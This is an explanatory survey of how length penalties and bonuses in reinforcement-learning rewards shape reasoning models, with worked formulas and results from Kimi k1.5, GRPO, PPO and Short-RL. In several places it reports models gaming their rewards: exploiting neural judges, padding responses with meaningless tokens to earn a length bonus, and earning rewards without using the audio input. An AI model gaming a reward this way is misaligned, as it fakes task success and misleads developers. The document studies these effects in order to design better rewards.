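# Length penalties and length bonuses in the rewards of reasoning models

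## Reward terms in the training of reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the model makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The reward depends mostly on whether the final answer is right, but developers often add a length term, an amount that depends on how long the response is, usually to get shorter responses and sometimes to get longer ones. A length term can save a lot of computing with little loss of accuracy. It can also dominate the training, so that the model learns to write responses of the favoured length but gets worse at solving the problems.

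### Tokens, chains of thought and checkable answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are roughly short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. The vocabulary includes an end-of-text token, and the response stops when that token is picked.

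*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes next-token prediction on trillions of tokens of existing text as the first stage of training. Models learn most of what they know in this stage. A second stage uses example replies to teach the model to follow instructions. Unlike these two stages, reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts at a problem, and for mathematics and programming the scoring needs no human judge.

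*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. This reasoning is the chain of thought. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, so the model can use intermediate results it has written there in later steps. A rule compared answers to mathematics problems with the known solutions, and a compiler ran the code for programming problems against test cases. Guo and colleagues chose not to use a second neural network to judge reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit such judges during long training runs.

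The simplest reward is the correctness term, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is hard to exploit but carries very little information. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIFF* that a nearly complete solution with one small slip gets the same score as a hopeless attempt. The term also ignores length. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer scores the same after 50 tokens as after 2,000.

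### From reward to advantage

A score of 1 means little by itself. On an easy problem nearly every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it marks a rare success that training should reinforce strongly. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, deals with this by comparing attempts at the same problem. The model samples a group of responses (16 per question in DeepSeek's case), and the algorithm turns each reward into an advantage:

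$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards of all G responses in the group.

If two of four responses to a problem are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The right responses each get an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and the wrong ones each get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the right responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that contributed nothing to the result.

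*OR Else* (2026) notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Some software divides by the group size minus one, which would give ±0.87 in this example instead of ±1, with the same signs. Software also usually adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all responses in a group score the same. If correctness is the only reward, the model learns nothing from such a group, because every response's score equals the mean.

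### Why developers care about length

A model generates tokens one at a time, and each takes computing time, so a long chain of thought costs the operator money and keeps the user waiting. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhu and Li, 2025) lists inference cost, slow replies to simple queries and a worse user experience among the reasons to shorten chains of thought. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 still reasons too much on easier questions.

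Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia found in *GDPO* that a small DeepSeek-R1 model with 1.5 billion parameters went past 4,000 tokens in 35.0% of its responses on MATH, a collection of competition problems, and in 91.5% on the harder American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

That gap between the two tests also shows the problem with shortening every response, since hard problems may need the tokens. When Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in one training run, accuracy and response length jumped. A developer has a reason to reward longer reasoning if a model gives up early on difficult problems, and to penalise it if the computing bill is large.

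Length alone does not show whether a response is well reasoned. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that proposes queries to match what a user is looking for, notes that a response may be short because the user's intent is obvious or because the model has guessed a popular query without using the input. A long response may be repetitive, or it may contain an inference that the answer depends on. Some designs therefore try to make the length term depend on the problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the length penalty on correct answers to problems that the model seldom solves. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares the model's accuracy with short and long reasoning on each question, then rewards shorter or longer reasoning depending on which was more accurate.

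### Adding length to the reward

Most of these methods share one form, which Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use to compare them:

total reward = correctness + weight × length term

A length penalty lowers the reward for longer responses, and a length bonus raises it. A weight sets how much length counts relative to correctness. The length term can be linear in the number of tokens or more complex. For example, *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) bases the term on where a response's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group, and the cosine length reward follows a cosine curve.

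The term's effect depends a good deal on which responses it applies to. The table below gives the total reward for four responses when the maximum length is 10,000 tokens and the weight is 0.3. Lee and colleagues tested both penalties; the bonus is the mirror image of the first penalty.

| Response | Correctness only | Penalty on every response | Correct-only penalty | Bonus on every response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
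| Right, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 1.06 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0.82 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | 0 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Wrong, 6,000 tokens | 0 | −0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |

Both right responses score higher than both wrong ones in every column, so a developer checking the numbers would see no problem. The important difference is in the bottom two rows, which show the wrong responses. With a penalty on every response, a short wrong answer scores higher than a long one, and if the model cannot yet solve a problem, its reward varies only with length. With a bonus, the longer wrong answer scores higher. If the length term applies only to correct answers, all wrong answers score zero, and length affects the reward only once the model has solved the problem.

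The correct-only penalty in the table consists of positive amounts, and Lee and colleagues call it a brevity bonus. It is still a length penalty as the term is used here, because longer responses receive less reward. The sign is a poor guide to whether a term is a penalty or a bonus, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, so adding the same amount to every reward in a group leaves the advantages unchanged.

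A length penalty applied only to right answers can still make a long right answer score lower than a wrong one if its weight is too large. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a reward of 1 − γ × length for a right answer, with length in tokens, and 0 for a wrong one, and specifies that γ must be small so that length does not dominate the reward. Longer responses require a smaller γ. At γ = 0.0001, a right answer of 5,000 tokens earns 0.5, but one of 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, less than a wrong answer.

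A token limit can affect the reward without being a term in the sum. The software stops the response when it reaches a set number of tokens. If the model has not yet given its answer, there is nothing to check, and the response loses the correctness term however sound its reasoning was. Developers can make this loss more gradual. *Apriel-Reasoner*, for example, applies a penalty that grows linearly through a buffer zone just before the maximum. Nearly all training runs have some limit because memory and time are finite, so nearly all put some pressure on length even without a length term.

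### Why length is easy to change

To shorten its responses, a model only needs to make the end-of-text token more probable at an earlier point, though in practice it must also close its reasoning and put something in the answer field, which takes a few more tokens. The same adjustment works on algebra, geometry and programming, whether or not the model understands the problem. Lengthening responses is no harder, since the model can give the end-of-text token a low probability and continue with any text. The model has no similarly general way to be right more often. It has to find a valid line of reasoning for each kind of problem, and on hard problems most of its attempts fail and give it little to learn from.

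The length term also supplies feedback far more steadily. Two responses to a problem rarely have exactly the same number of tokens, so almost every group contains some that the length term favours over others. The correctness term separates responses only when the group contains both right and wrong answers. Li and colleagues make the point algebraically. With R for correctness, S for the length term and λ for the weight, the top line of the advantage formula becomes

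(R − mean of R) + λ × (S − mean of S)

If every response in the group is wrong, the first bracket is zero, so only the second remains, and dividing by the standard deviation may enlarge it.

Liu and colleagues observed this in training. They gave their 1.5-billion-parameter model one point for a right answer and one point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens, whether right or wrong. Within roughly the first 100 of 500 training steps, the model was earning almost the full length reward, while its correctness score had dropped. After GRPO training, the share of AIME responses over 4,000 tokens had fallen from 91.5% to 10.8%, and accuracy on that test had fallen from 29.8% to 23.1%. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, an easier set, long responses fell from 67.5% to 3.2%, but accuracy rose slightly, from 62.0% to 64.5%. These figures compare the model before and after training,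 which also cut responses off at 8,000 tokens, so they don't isolate the effect of the length term. The early drop in correctness, which occurred while the model was learning to satisfy the easier length term, is more informative.

A length bonus can lead a model to pad its responses. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports on a model whose responses shrank sharply after about 70 training steps. Its developers added a reward that rose with length. The responses got longer, but the model filled them with repetitive, meaningless tokens up to its context limit, and accuracy fell.

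One precaution is to give the length term less influence than correctness. *To Think or Not to Think* describes correctness as the principal component of its reward, but its formula does less to ensure this than the description suggests. The correctness term is 0 or 1, and the length term is the response's share of the maximum length, added or subtracted at full weight. When the formula penalises length, a right answer that uses 95% of the allowance scores 0.05, and a wrong answer that uses 5% scores −0.05. The right answer still scores higher, but only by 0.1, and a model can get −0.05 on any problem by stopping almost at once. Liu and colleagues found that a model given one easy and one hard reward often maximises the easy one, even when the hard one has more weight, unless the difference in weight is large enough to make up for the difference in difficulty.

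Li and colleagues go further and attribute the problem to adding the two terms at all, because this lets a model gain reward through length without succeeding at the task. If so, giving the length term a smaller weight does not remove the shortcut. Yet developers use additive length terms, and some of them get shorter responses without losing accuracy. It remains to be explained when a term meant to shape correct answers starts to displace them.

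## Why responses change length when only correctness is rewarded

Response length changes during reinforcement learning even when the reward has no length term. Any length term acts on top of that change, so the same penalty can be too weak to hold length down in one run and far too strong in another where responses were already getting shorter.

### Growth up to the limit

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no length term. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought by imitating a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. The problem and response together had to fit in a context window of 16K tokens. The researchers used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which predicts the reward with a second network, the value network, whereas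 GRPO compares a response's reward with the mean of its group.

Responses from both models grew until they reached the window's limit. Many were then cut off before giving an answer and earned no reward, so accuracy fell, dropping to near zero at its lowest point. The length of Llama's responses fluctuated more than Qwen's. The share of responses that overran the window levelled off before it reached 100%, and Yeo and colleagues took this as a sign that the lost reward had begun to limit length. They designed the cosine length reward to address these problems.

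The growth in response length is unsurprising if long reasoning helps. Growth past the window is harder to explain, because a response that exceeds it scores zero.

### Longer reasoning can solve more problems

The usual explanation is that longer responses are correct more often, so training reinforces them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and its responses grew longer as it became more accurate. Accuracy also jumped when Guo and colleagues doubled the response limit. Many researchers took the added length as evidence that the model had learned to check its own work.

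Yeo and colleagues also have some evidence for this. Llama-3.1-8B scored over 70% on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, after imitating long chains of thought, but scored below 55% after imitating short ones. The long and short examples came from different teacher models, though, so length was not the only difference.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already produced self-checking remarks such as "wait" and "aha" before DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train it into R1-Zero. R1-Zero made such remarks more often, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

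*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four olympiad problems, chosen because the model never solved them. Every response was wrong and received a reward of −0.5, regardless of length, but the responses still grew longer. Better reasoning therefore cannot be the whole explanation for the growth, at least under PPO.

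### How the loss can favour long wrong answers

Each update adjusts the model to reduce a loss computed from the advantages of all the tokens. In PPO, the setting λ controls how far back through the response the final reward has an effect. At the common value of 0.95, the reward's influence shrinks by 5% with each token further from the end, so less than 1% of it remains 100 tokens back. The penalty for a wrong answer therefore falls almost entirely on the last few dozen tokens, including the end-of-text token, and the model learns not to end the response there.

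Fatemi and colleagues put this in terms of the average loss. For a response of T tokens, it is roughly

$$-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where R is the final reward minus the value network's prediction. If R is −0.5 and λ is 0.95, the average loss is 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000. Fatemi and colleagues show that loss fell as length rose in their four-problem run, and they take this as direct evidence that minimising the loss drives the growth. The correlation is weaker evidence than that. By their own formula the loss falls whenever responses get longer, whatever made them longer. The growth on unsolvable problems is the stronger finding. The formula also requires λ below 1. At λ = 1 the average no longer shrinks with length, and Fatemi and colleagues warn that errors in the value network's predictions can then make training slow or unstable.

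GRPO has no λ and gives every token in a response the same advantage. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute its length bias to the original GRPO loss, which divides each response's contribution by that response's length because it averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over the responses in the group.

In the previous section's group of two right and two wrong answers, both wrong answers have an advantage of −1. If one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, dividing by length gives each token of the short one a penalty of 0.001 and each token of the long one a penalty of 0.0001. Training therefore discourages the model only a tenth as strongly from repeating any given step of the long answer. Among right answers, the tokens of a short one get more reinforcement. If the loss instead gave every token in the group equal weight, tokens in both wrong answers would carry the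 same penalty, and the long answer as a whole would count ten times as much as the short one.

Fatemi and colleagues object that this argument accounts only for the denominator. A longer response also has more tokens to add up, so its total penalty is the same as a short one's. This is correct, since both wrong answers in the example have a total of −1. They instead attribute the added length to the end-of-text token. When the advantage is negative, making that token less likely reduces the loss, so the model learns to keep writing. The two arguments are more compatible than the objection suggests, because a response has only one end-of-text token, and in the long wrong answer that token receives a tenth of the penalty.

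Liu, Chen and colleagues tested their explanation with Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which divides by a constant instead of by response length. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with both algorithms and a plain 0-or-1 reward. Responses lengthened under both while the reward was rising. Once the reward levelled off, they kept lengthening under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO, and on the test problems Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. This is good evidence that some of the growth is unrelated to better reasoning. But Dr. GRPO also drops the standard deviation from the advantage, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the division.

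The division probably also affected the run by Yeo and colleagues, who used OpenRLHF. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected, including OpenRLHF, although PPO's published formula does not contain it.

If wrong answers cause the growth, harder training problems should cause more of it. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) predicts this, with responses lengthening until the model can solve most of the questions. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when the training data included wrong responses as well as right ones. But GRPO's advantages sum to zero in each group. If only one of 16 responses is right, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each wrong one gets about −0.26, so the wrong answers do not outweigh it just because there are more of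 them. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes for this reason that the bias matters little in GRPO, but finds it more serious in GSPO, a variant that applies its update limits to whole responses rather than single tokens.

### Do the explanations conflict?

Han and colleagues conclude from a derivation in *CLIFF* that GRPO lengthens responses if and only if the right ones are longer than the wrong ones. This seems to contradict the argument about wrong answers.

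Their derivation counts how often a model continued and how often it stopped. A response of n tokens contains n − 1 tokens at which the model went on writing and one at which it ended. Reinforcing a right answer therefore encourages continuing at n − 1 places and stopping at one, and penalising a wrong answer does the opposite. Summed over a group, this comes to

net push towards length = N × σ × (mean length of right answers − mean length of wrong answers)

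where N is the number of responses and σ the standard deviation of their rewards. If both right answers in the example have 1,000 tokens, the means are 1,000 and 5,500, and the result is 4 × 0.5 × (−4,500) = −9,000, a push towards shorter responses.

The papers assume different losses. Both Fatemi and colleagues and Liu, Chen and colleagues analyse the original GRPO loss, which divides by each response's own length. Han and colleagues divide by the total number of tokens in the group, which weights all tokens equally. The DAPO algorithm introduced this form.

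In the example, weighting all tokens equally gives −9,000 / 13,000 = −0.69. The original GRPO loss gives about −0.00045, because the 10,000 tokens of the long wrong answer together weigh no more than the 1,000 tokens of the short one. Long wrong answers would otherwise push the model toward shorter responses, but dividing by response length removes nearly all of that pressure. The Dr. GRPO result also fits this explanation, since that algorithm weights tokens equally too and its wrong answers came out shorter.

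So the choice of loss resolves most of the conflict, but it doesn't explain the growth, because the count in the example is slightly negative even with the division. The formula is also crude, because it assumes the response is equally likely to stop at every token. In the middle of a sentence, the end-of-text token has almost no probability, and changing a token there has little effect on where the response ends.

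Measurements raise a further difficulty. Responses lengthened gradually in the GRPO runs that Han and colleagues themselves report, which by their formula requires right answers to be longer than wrong ones. Other researchers usually find the reverse:

- Fatemi and colleagues report that the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged 3,518 tokens on right answers to MATH-500 and 11,519 on wrong ones. Those averages mix easy and hard problems, and hard problems produce both long responses and errors.
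- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) finds longer wrong answers during GRPO training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base.
- Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, find them in training runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B.

Huang and colleagues compared weighting all tokens equally with the original GRPO averaging, keeping everything else the same, and found that the better method depended on the model. Equal token weights have a drawback when wrong answers are longer, because the penalties then outweigh the reinforcement. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on a mathematics collection called Polaris, peaked at an average of 48.4% across six tests with equal token weights and finished at 43.5%. With the original averaging, it peaked at 48.1% and finished at 46.1%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on the same problems, did better with equal token weights, finishing at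 32.9% against 31.7%. Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to response lengths, which varied more overall for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but generally differed less between right and wrong answers.

### Responses that shrink

Responses can also get shorter without a length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on moderately sized sets of mathematics problems often shortens responses at first without reducing accuracy, which suggests that much of the original text was unnecessary.

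They also produced a less benign case by running GRPO on problems the model could not solve. Every reward in a group was equal, so the model could learn only from the standard penalty for drifting from its starting point. Under that penalty, the length of the shortest responses dropped sharply. PPO, by contrast, had lengthened responses on unsolvable problems.

In some tasks a model can find the right answer with hardly any reasoning. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about speech, music and other sounds. Their baseline reward has one part for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right tags. A model that picks the right answer can earn both parts with only a few words between the reasoning tags, so this reward does not keep the reasoning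 from getting shorter. Yu and colleagues point out that the model may earn both parts without attending to the audio.

Yu and colleagues' full method adds a score from a second model that judges the reasoning against criteria written for each question. Longer reasoning tends to meet more criteria, so they balance this score with a length penalty. They report that reasoning settles at a stable length instead of shrinking to almost nothing or growing without bound. Using the penalty without the criteria score would only add to the pressure to shorten reasoning.

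### What a length term has to correct

If responses grow because the extra reasoning solves problems, the growth doesn't need correcting. A length penalty then reduces accuracy to save compute, and the developer has to decide how many tokens a correct answer justifies.

When responses grow because of how training treats wrong answers, a different remedy is needed. A length penalty on correct answers alone doesn't directly affect wrong ones. A penalty on every response does, but it also teaches the model to give up early on problems it cannot solve. Changing how the loss averages over tokens avoids adding a new reward for the model to exploit, though Huang and colleagues' results show that it can also reduce accuracy. In a run like the one by Yeo and colleagues, any correction also has to take effect before responses reach the context window's limit.

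When responses are already shrinking, a length penalty does further harm if the lost text was useful. A length bonus would restore the lost length, but the model can earn it by padding. Yu and colleagues reward the content of the reasoning, which also encourages longer responses but is harder to exploit with filler.

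## The Kimi k1.5 length penalty and its correct-only successors

Much of the later work on length penalties starts from a formula that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in its January 2025 report on the reasoning model Kimi k1.5. The Kimi Team saw responses grow much longer during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose too, so they did not regard the growth as a fault in itself, but they added a penalty to make the model use fewer tokens.

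### The formula

The penalty scores each response by its position between the shortest and longest responses in its group:

$$\lambda = 0.5 - \frac{\text{length} - \text{shortest}}{\text{longest} - \text{shortest}}$$

Each response gets a length score λ, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. (This λ is unrelated to the PPO setting of the same name.) A right answer receives λ as its length term. A wrong answer receives λ or 0, whichever is smaller, so a long wrong answer loses reward but a short one gains none. If all the responses have the same length, every length term is 0. The total reward is the correctness term plus the length term multiplied by a weight, which the Kimi Team does not disclose.

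Here is the calculation for a group of four responses at a weight of 1:

| Response | λ | Length term | Total reward | Total minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.875 |
| Right, 4,000 tokens | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | +0.375 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.875 |

Both right answers score higher than both wrong ones. Right answers outscore wrong ones in any group as long as the weight is below 2, because a right answer scores at least 1 − 0.5 × weight, even when it is the longest response, and a wrong answer scores at most 0.

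The last column is close to what Kimi's training algorithm uses. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but does not divide by the standard deviation. If the reward depended only on correctness, both right answers would get +0.5 and both wrong ones −0.5. The length penalty reinforces the shorter right answer more than twice as strongly as the longer one. It also discourages the long wrong answer more than the short one, whereas the cosine length reward penalizes longer wrong answers less.

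### Side effects of comparing lengths within a group

Because λ depends only on a response's position in the group, the size of the length differences doesn't affect it. If a group's shortest and longest responses are both correct and have 1,000 and 1,010 tokens, they receive the full +0.5 and −0.5, just as they would with 1,000 and 20,000 tokens. A model gains nothing useful by learning to cut ten tokens, the length of a short phrase.

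Conversely, one extremely long response shrinks the differences between the others. If three right answers have 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 tokens and a fourth response has 32,000, the first three get 0.50, 0.48 and 0.47, so the penalty hardly distinguishes an answer from one twice as long. *ERR+* (2026) gives this as a reason to abandon the linear scale. Its reward measures how many standard deviations a response's length is from the group mean, then passes the result through a curve that levels off at both ends. The improvement is limited, especially in small groups, because the extreme response also inflates the standard deviation.

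Kimi's formula also shares the main weakness of a penalty on every response. When a group has no right answer, the model learns only to be shorter. If all four responses in the table were wrong, their length terms would be 0, 0, −0.25 and −0.5, with a mean of about −0.19. At a weight of 1, the two shorter responses would score 0.19 above the mean, and the two longer ones 0.06 and 0.31 below it.

The cap at zero does not prevent this. Short wrong answers get no bonus, but the algorithm compares rewards with the group mean, and in this group zero is above the mean. *ERR+* keeps the same cap, so its reward has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty directly and concluded that any method that penalises the length of wrong answers is prone to collapse if training goes on long enough, with response length and accuracy both falling sharply.

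Kimi's choice of training problems probably made such groups more common, because the team sampled problems in proportion to the model's failure rate on each one. But the team also started with easier problems and moved on to harder ones, which would have reduced the number of such groups early on.

### A delayed start

In preliminary experiments, the Kimi Team found that the penalty could slow the early phase of training. They therefore began training without a length penalty, then switched on a constant one for the rest of training, although they describe this as gradually warming up the penalty.

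The team does not explain the slowdown. Groups with no right answer may be part of the reason, since they are most common while the model is weak. Early in training, the model may also need long attempts to discover methods it can later carry out in fewer steps. The team's ablation experiments, which change one part of the method at a time, cover model size, sampling and the use of negative feedback on wrong answers. None removes the length penalty, so its contribution to the finished model is unknown.

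### From long reasoning to short

The team used the penalty again in a separate stage, called long2short, to produce a version of the model that reasons briefly. After ordinary reinforcement learning, they chose the model with the best balance between accuracy and token use. They then trained it further with the length penalty and a much lower maximum response length.

The short version scored 60.8% on AIME 2024, averaged over eight runs, and used an average of 3,272 tokens per response. The long-reasoning version of Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5%. The gap was much smaller on the easier MATH-500, where the short version scored 94.6% and the long version 96.2%. Shorter reasoning therefore lowered accuracy mainly on hard problems. Even on AIME, the short version scored far above DeepSeek-V3 (39.2%) and GPT-4o (9.3%), which do not produce long chains of thought.

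The team compared this stage with three cheaper ways to shorten responses:

- averaging the weights of a long-reasoning model and a short-reasoning one
- fine-tuning on the shortest right answer out of eight
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, here with a short right answer as the better one.

Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the number of tokens used. It is unclear how much of this came from the penalty, because the reinforcement learning stage also lowered the token limit. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) raises this problem for research on short reasoning in general. Training in a short context may shorten a model's outputs even without a length term, so a fair test needs a comparison run with the same limit and no length term.

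### Applying the penalty from the beginning

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, tested the penalty without the delay. They applied Kimi's formula from the first step while training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles involving two to eight people, using the setup of an earlier project, Logic-RL. They also used three existing mathematics setups, each with its own training problems and settings. DeepScaleR starts from the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Reason start from Qwen2.5-7B.

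Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) published a revised version, *Shorten After You're Right*, in the Findings of ACL 2026. It replaces the results for the immediate penalty with results for a delayed one, added in a later stage after ordinary reinforcement learning. The table combines results from both versions and shows accuracy at the end of training, with the average response length in tokens in brackets. The last column is Yuan and colleagues' own method.

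| Setup | No length term | Kimi penalty from the start | Kimi penalty in a later stage | Short-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-RL | 79% (2,632) | 9% (33) | 82% (763) | 93% (535) |
| DeepScaleR | 47.2% (3,072) | 0% (9) | 46.8% (1,678) | 48.0% (1,700) |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 43.0% (840) | 0% (8) | 43.3% (621) | 42.9% (670) |
| SimpleRL-Reason | 42.2% (791) | 0.1% (9) | 42.8% (601) | 43.9% (620) |

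The penalty caused a collapse in all four setups when it was applied from the start. The same formula removed between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the tokens when applied later, with little change in accuracy. This supports Kimi's decision to delay the penalty and suggests that the formula is much less dangerous once a model has finished its main training.

It is less clear why waiting helps. The DeepScaleR run ended with nine-token responses and no correct answers, even though its starting model could already solve many competition problems. The trouble is therefore probably not just that weak models seldom find right answers.

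With the weight of 1, right answers still scored higher than wrong ones. In the mathematics runs, a right answer in the required format received 3 points, a wrong answer in that format −0.5, and a response in the wrong format −3. Even the longest right answer therefore scored at least 2.5 after the penalty, while no wrong answer scored more than −0.5. Training collapsed anyway, so checking that right answers always score higher is not enough to establish that a length penalty is safe.

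Yuan and colleagues also tried weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 on the logic puzzles. They report that the method remained vulnerable to the same failure whatever the weight.

Their explanation is that the penalty suppresses exploration, meaning the variety of approaches the model tries and can learn from. To test this, they measured how much responses differed in meaning, vocabulary and sentence structure during one pass through the training data. Diversity gradually fell with the Kimi penalty at a weight of 0.1, but not when they restricted the penalty as described below, even at a weight of 1. This fits their explanation, but diversity fell as responses got shorter, and the measurement does not show which caused the other.

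The results are also worse than those of Kimi Team and colleagues, who describe only a slower start. Several differences could explain this. Kimi's length-penalty weight may have been small, and the team had fine-tuned the model on long chains of thought before reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues used GRPO for the mathematics runs, which divides by the standard deviation and can therefore enlarge a small length term.

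### Short-RL

A delayed penalty has one practical drawback: the model still writes long responses in the first stage, and those tokens are a large part of the training cost. Yuan and colleagues wanted to shorten responses during the main stage. Their method, Short-RL, keeps Kimi's formula and adds three conditions:

- Only right answers receive a length term, and the shortest and longest lengths in the formula come from right answers alone.
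- Right answers close to the shortest one all receive +0.5. The tolerance was 200 tokens for the logic puzzles and 50 or 100 for mathematics. Only answers beyond it receive λ.
- The length term applies only while the accuracy of the current batch is within a set margin of the best batch so far. The margin was 5 percentage points in three of the setups and 2 in the fourth.

In the earlier group of four responses, the correct 2,000-token response would receive +0.5, the correct 4,000-token response −0.5, and both wrong responses 0. If no response in a group is correct, they all receive a length reward of 0, which doesn't train the model to write less.

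The tolerance gives both the 1,000-token and 1,010-token answers +0.5, but the problem remains when the gap in length exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 200 tokens, correct answers of 1,000 and 1,210 tokens still receive +0.5 and −0.5 if they are the shortest and longest correct answers.

The third condition compares the model's accuracy with its own best result, so it switches the penalty off when accuracy dips but does not require accuracy to be high. If the margin is 5 points, a model that has never solved more than 5% of a batch always meets the condition. Yuan and colleagues found that the condition often switched the penalty off early in training and less often once accuracy had settled.

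Short-RL avoided collapse in all four setups. Averaged over training, its responses were 40% shorter on the logic puzzles than without a length term, and 33%, 11% and 21% shorter in the three mathematics setups. The delayed Kimi penalty does not shorten responses in its first stage, although in mathematics its final models gave responses about as short as Short-RL's.

Short-RL improved accuracy most on logic, reaching 93% compared with 79% without a length term. Shorter answers alone cannot explain the gain, because the delayed Kimi penalty also shortened answers a great deal but reached only 82%. The mathematics scores are better treated as unchanged. SimpleRL-Reason shows the largest gain there, 1.7 points averaged over five tests, but 1.3 of those points come from two additional correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

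Yuan and colleagues also tested the conditions separately on the logic puzzles. Restricting the penalty to correct answers was enough to prevent the most extreme shortening. But in the first version of their work, accuracy was still unstable with the tolerance added, so they introduced the accuracy condition. Removing the tolerance produced the shortest responses and lowered accuracy, while any value from 100 to 300 tokens worked well. Accuracy also fell when they widened the margin so far that the penalty always applied. A correct-only length term is therefore safer than Kimi's original, but it can still shorten responses too much.

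### Comparing right answers with their average length

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, developed a correct-only penalty at about the same time as the Kimi report. A wrong answer earns 0 in their method, whatever its length. A right answer earns

$$1 - \alpha \times \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the right answers to the same problem. The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, with 0.5 in the middle. The setting α controls the strength of the penalty and lies between 0 and 1.

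If two correct answers are 2,000 and 4,000 tokens long, their mean length is 3,000 tokens and the standard deviation is 1,000. The sigmoid gives 0.27 for the shorter answer and 0.73 for the longer one. If α is 0.2, their rewards are about 0.95 and 0.85. A correct answer of any length earns more than 1 − α, so it always scores higher than a wrong one when α is below 1. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* tests the same reward with α as high as 1, where an extremely long correct answer earns hardly more than a wrong one.

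This penalty compares a response with the average for its own problem, so hard problems, which need longer answers, do not attract a larger penalty. But like Kimi's, it ignores the absolute size of a difference in length. Correct answers of 1,000 and 1,010 tokens are also one standard deviation either side of their mean, so they too earn 0.95 and 0.85. Their rewards differ by only about 0.1, though, compared with a full point under Kimi's formula at a weight of 1.

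Arora and Zanette prove that maximising this reward does not reduce accuracy, assuming that the model can represent any distribution over responses and can produce a right answer to every problem. The best strategy is then to give the shortest right answer every time. The proof applies only to a model that maximises the reward, so it does not rule out a collapse during training.

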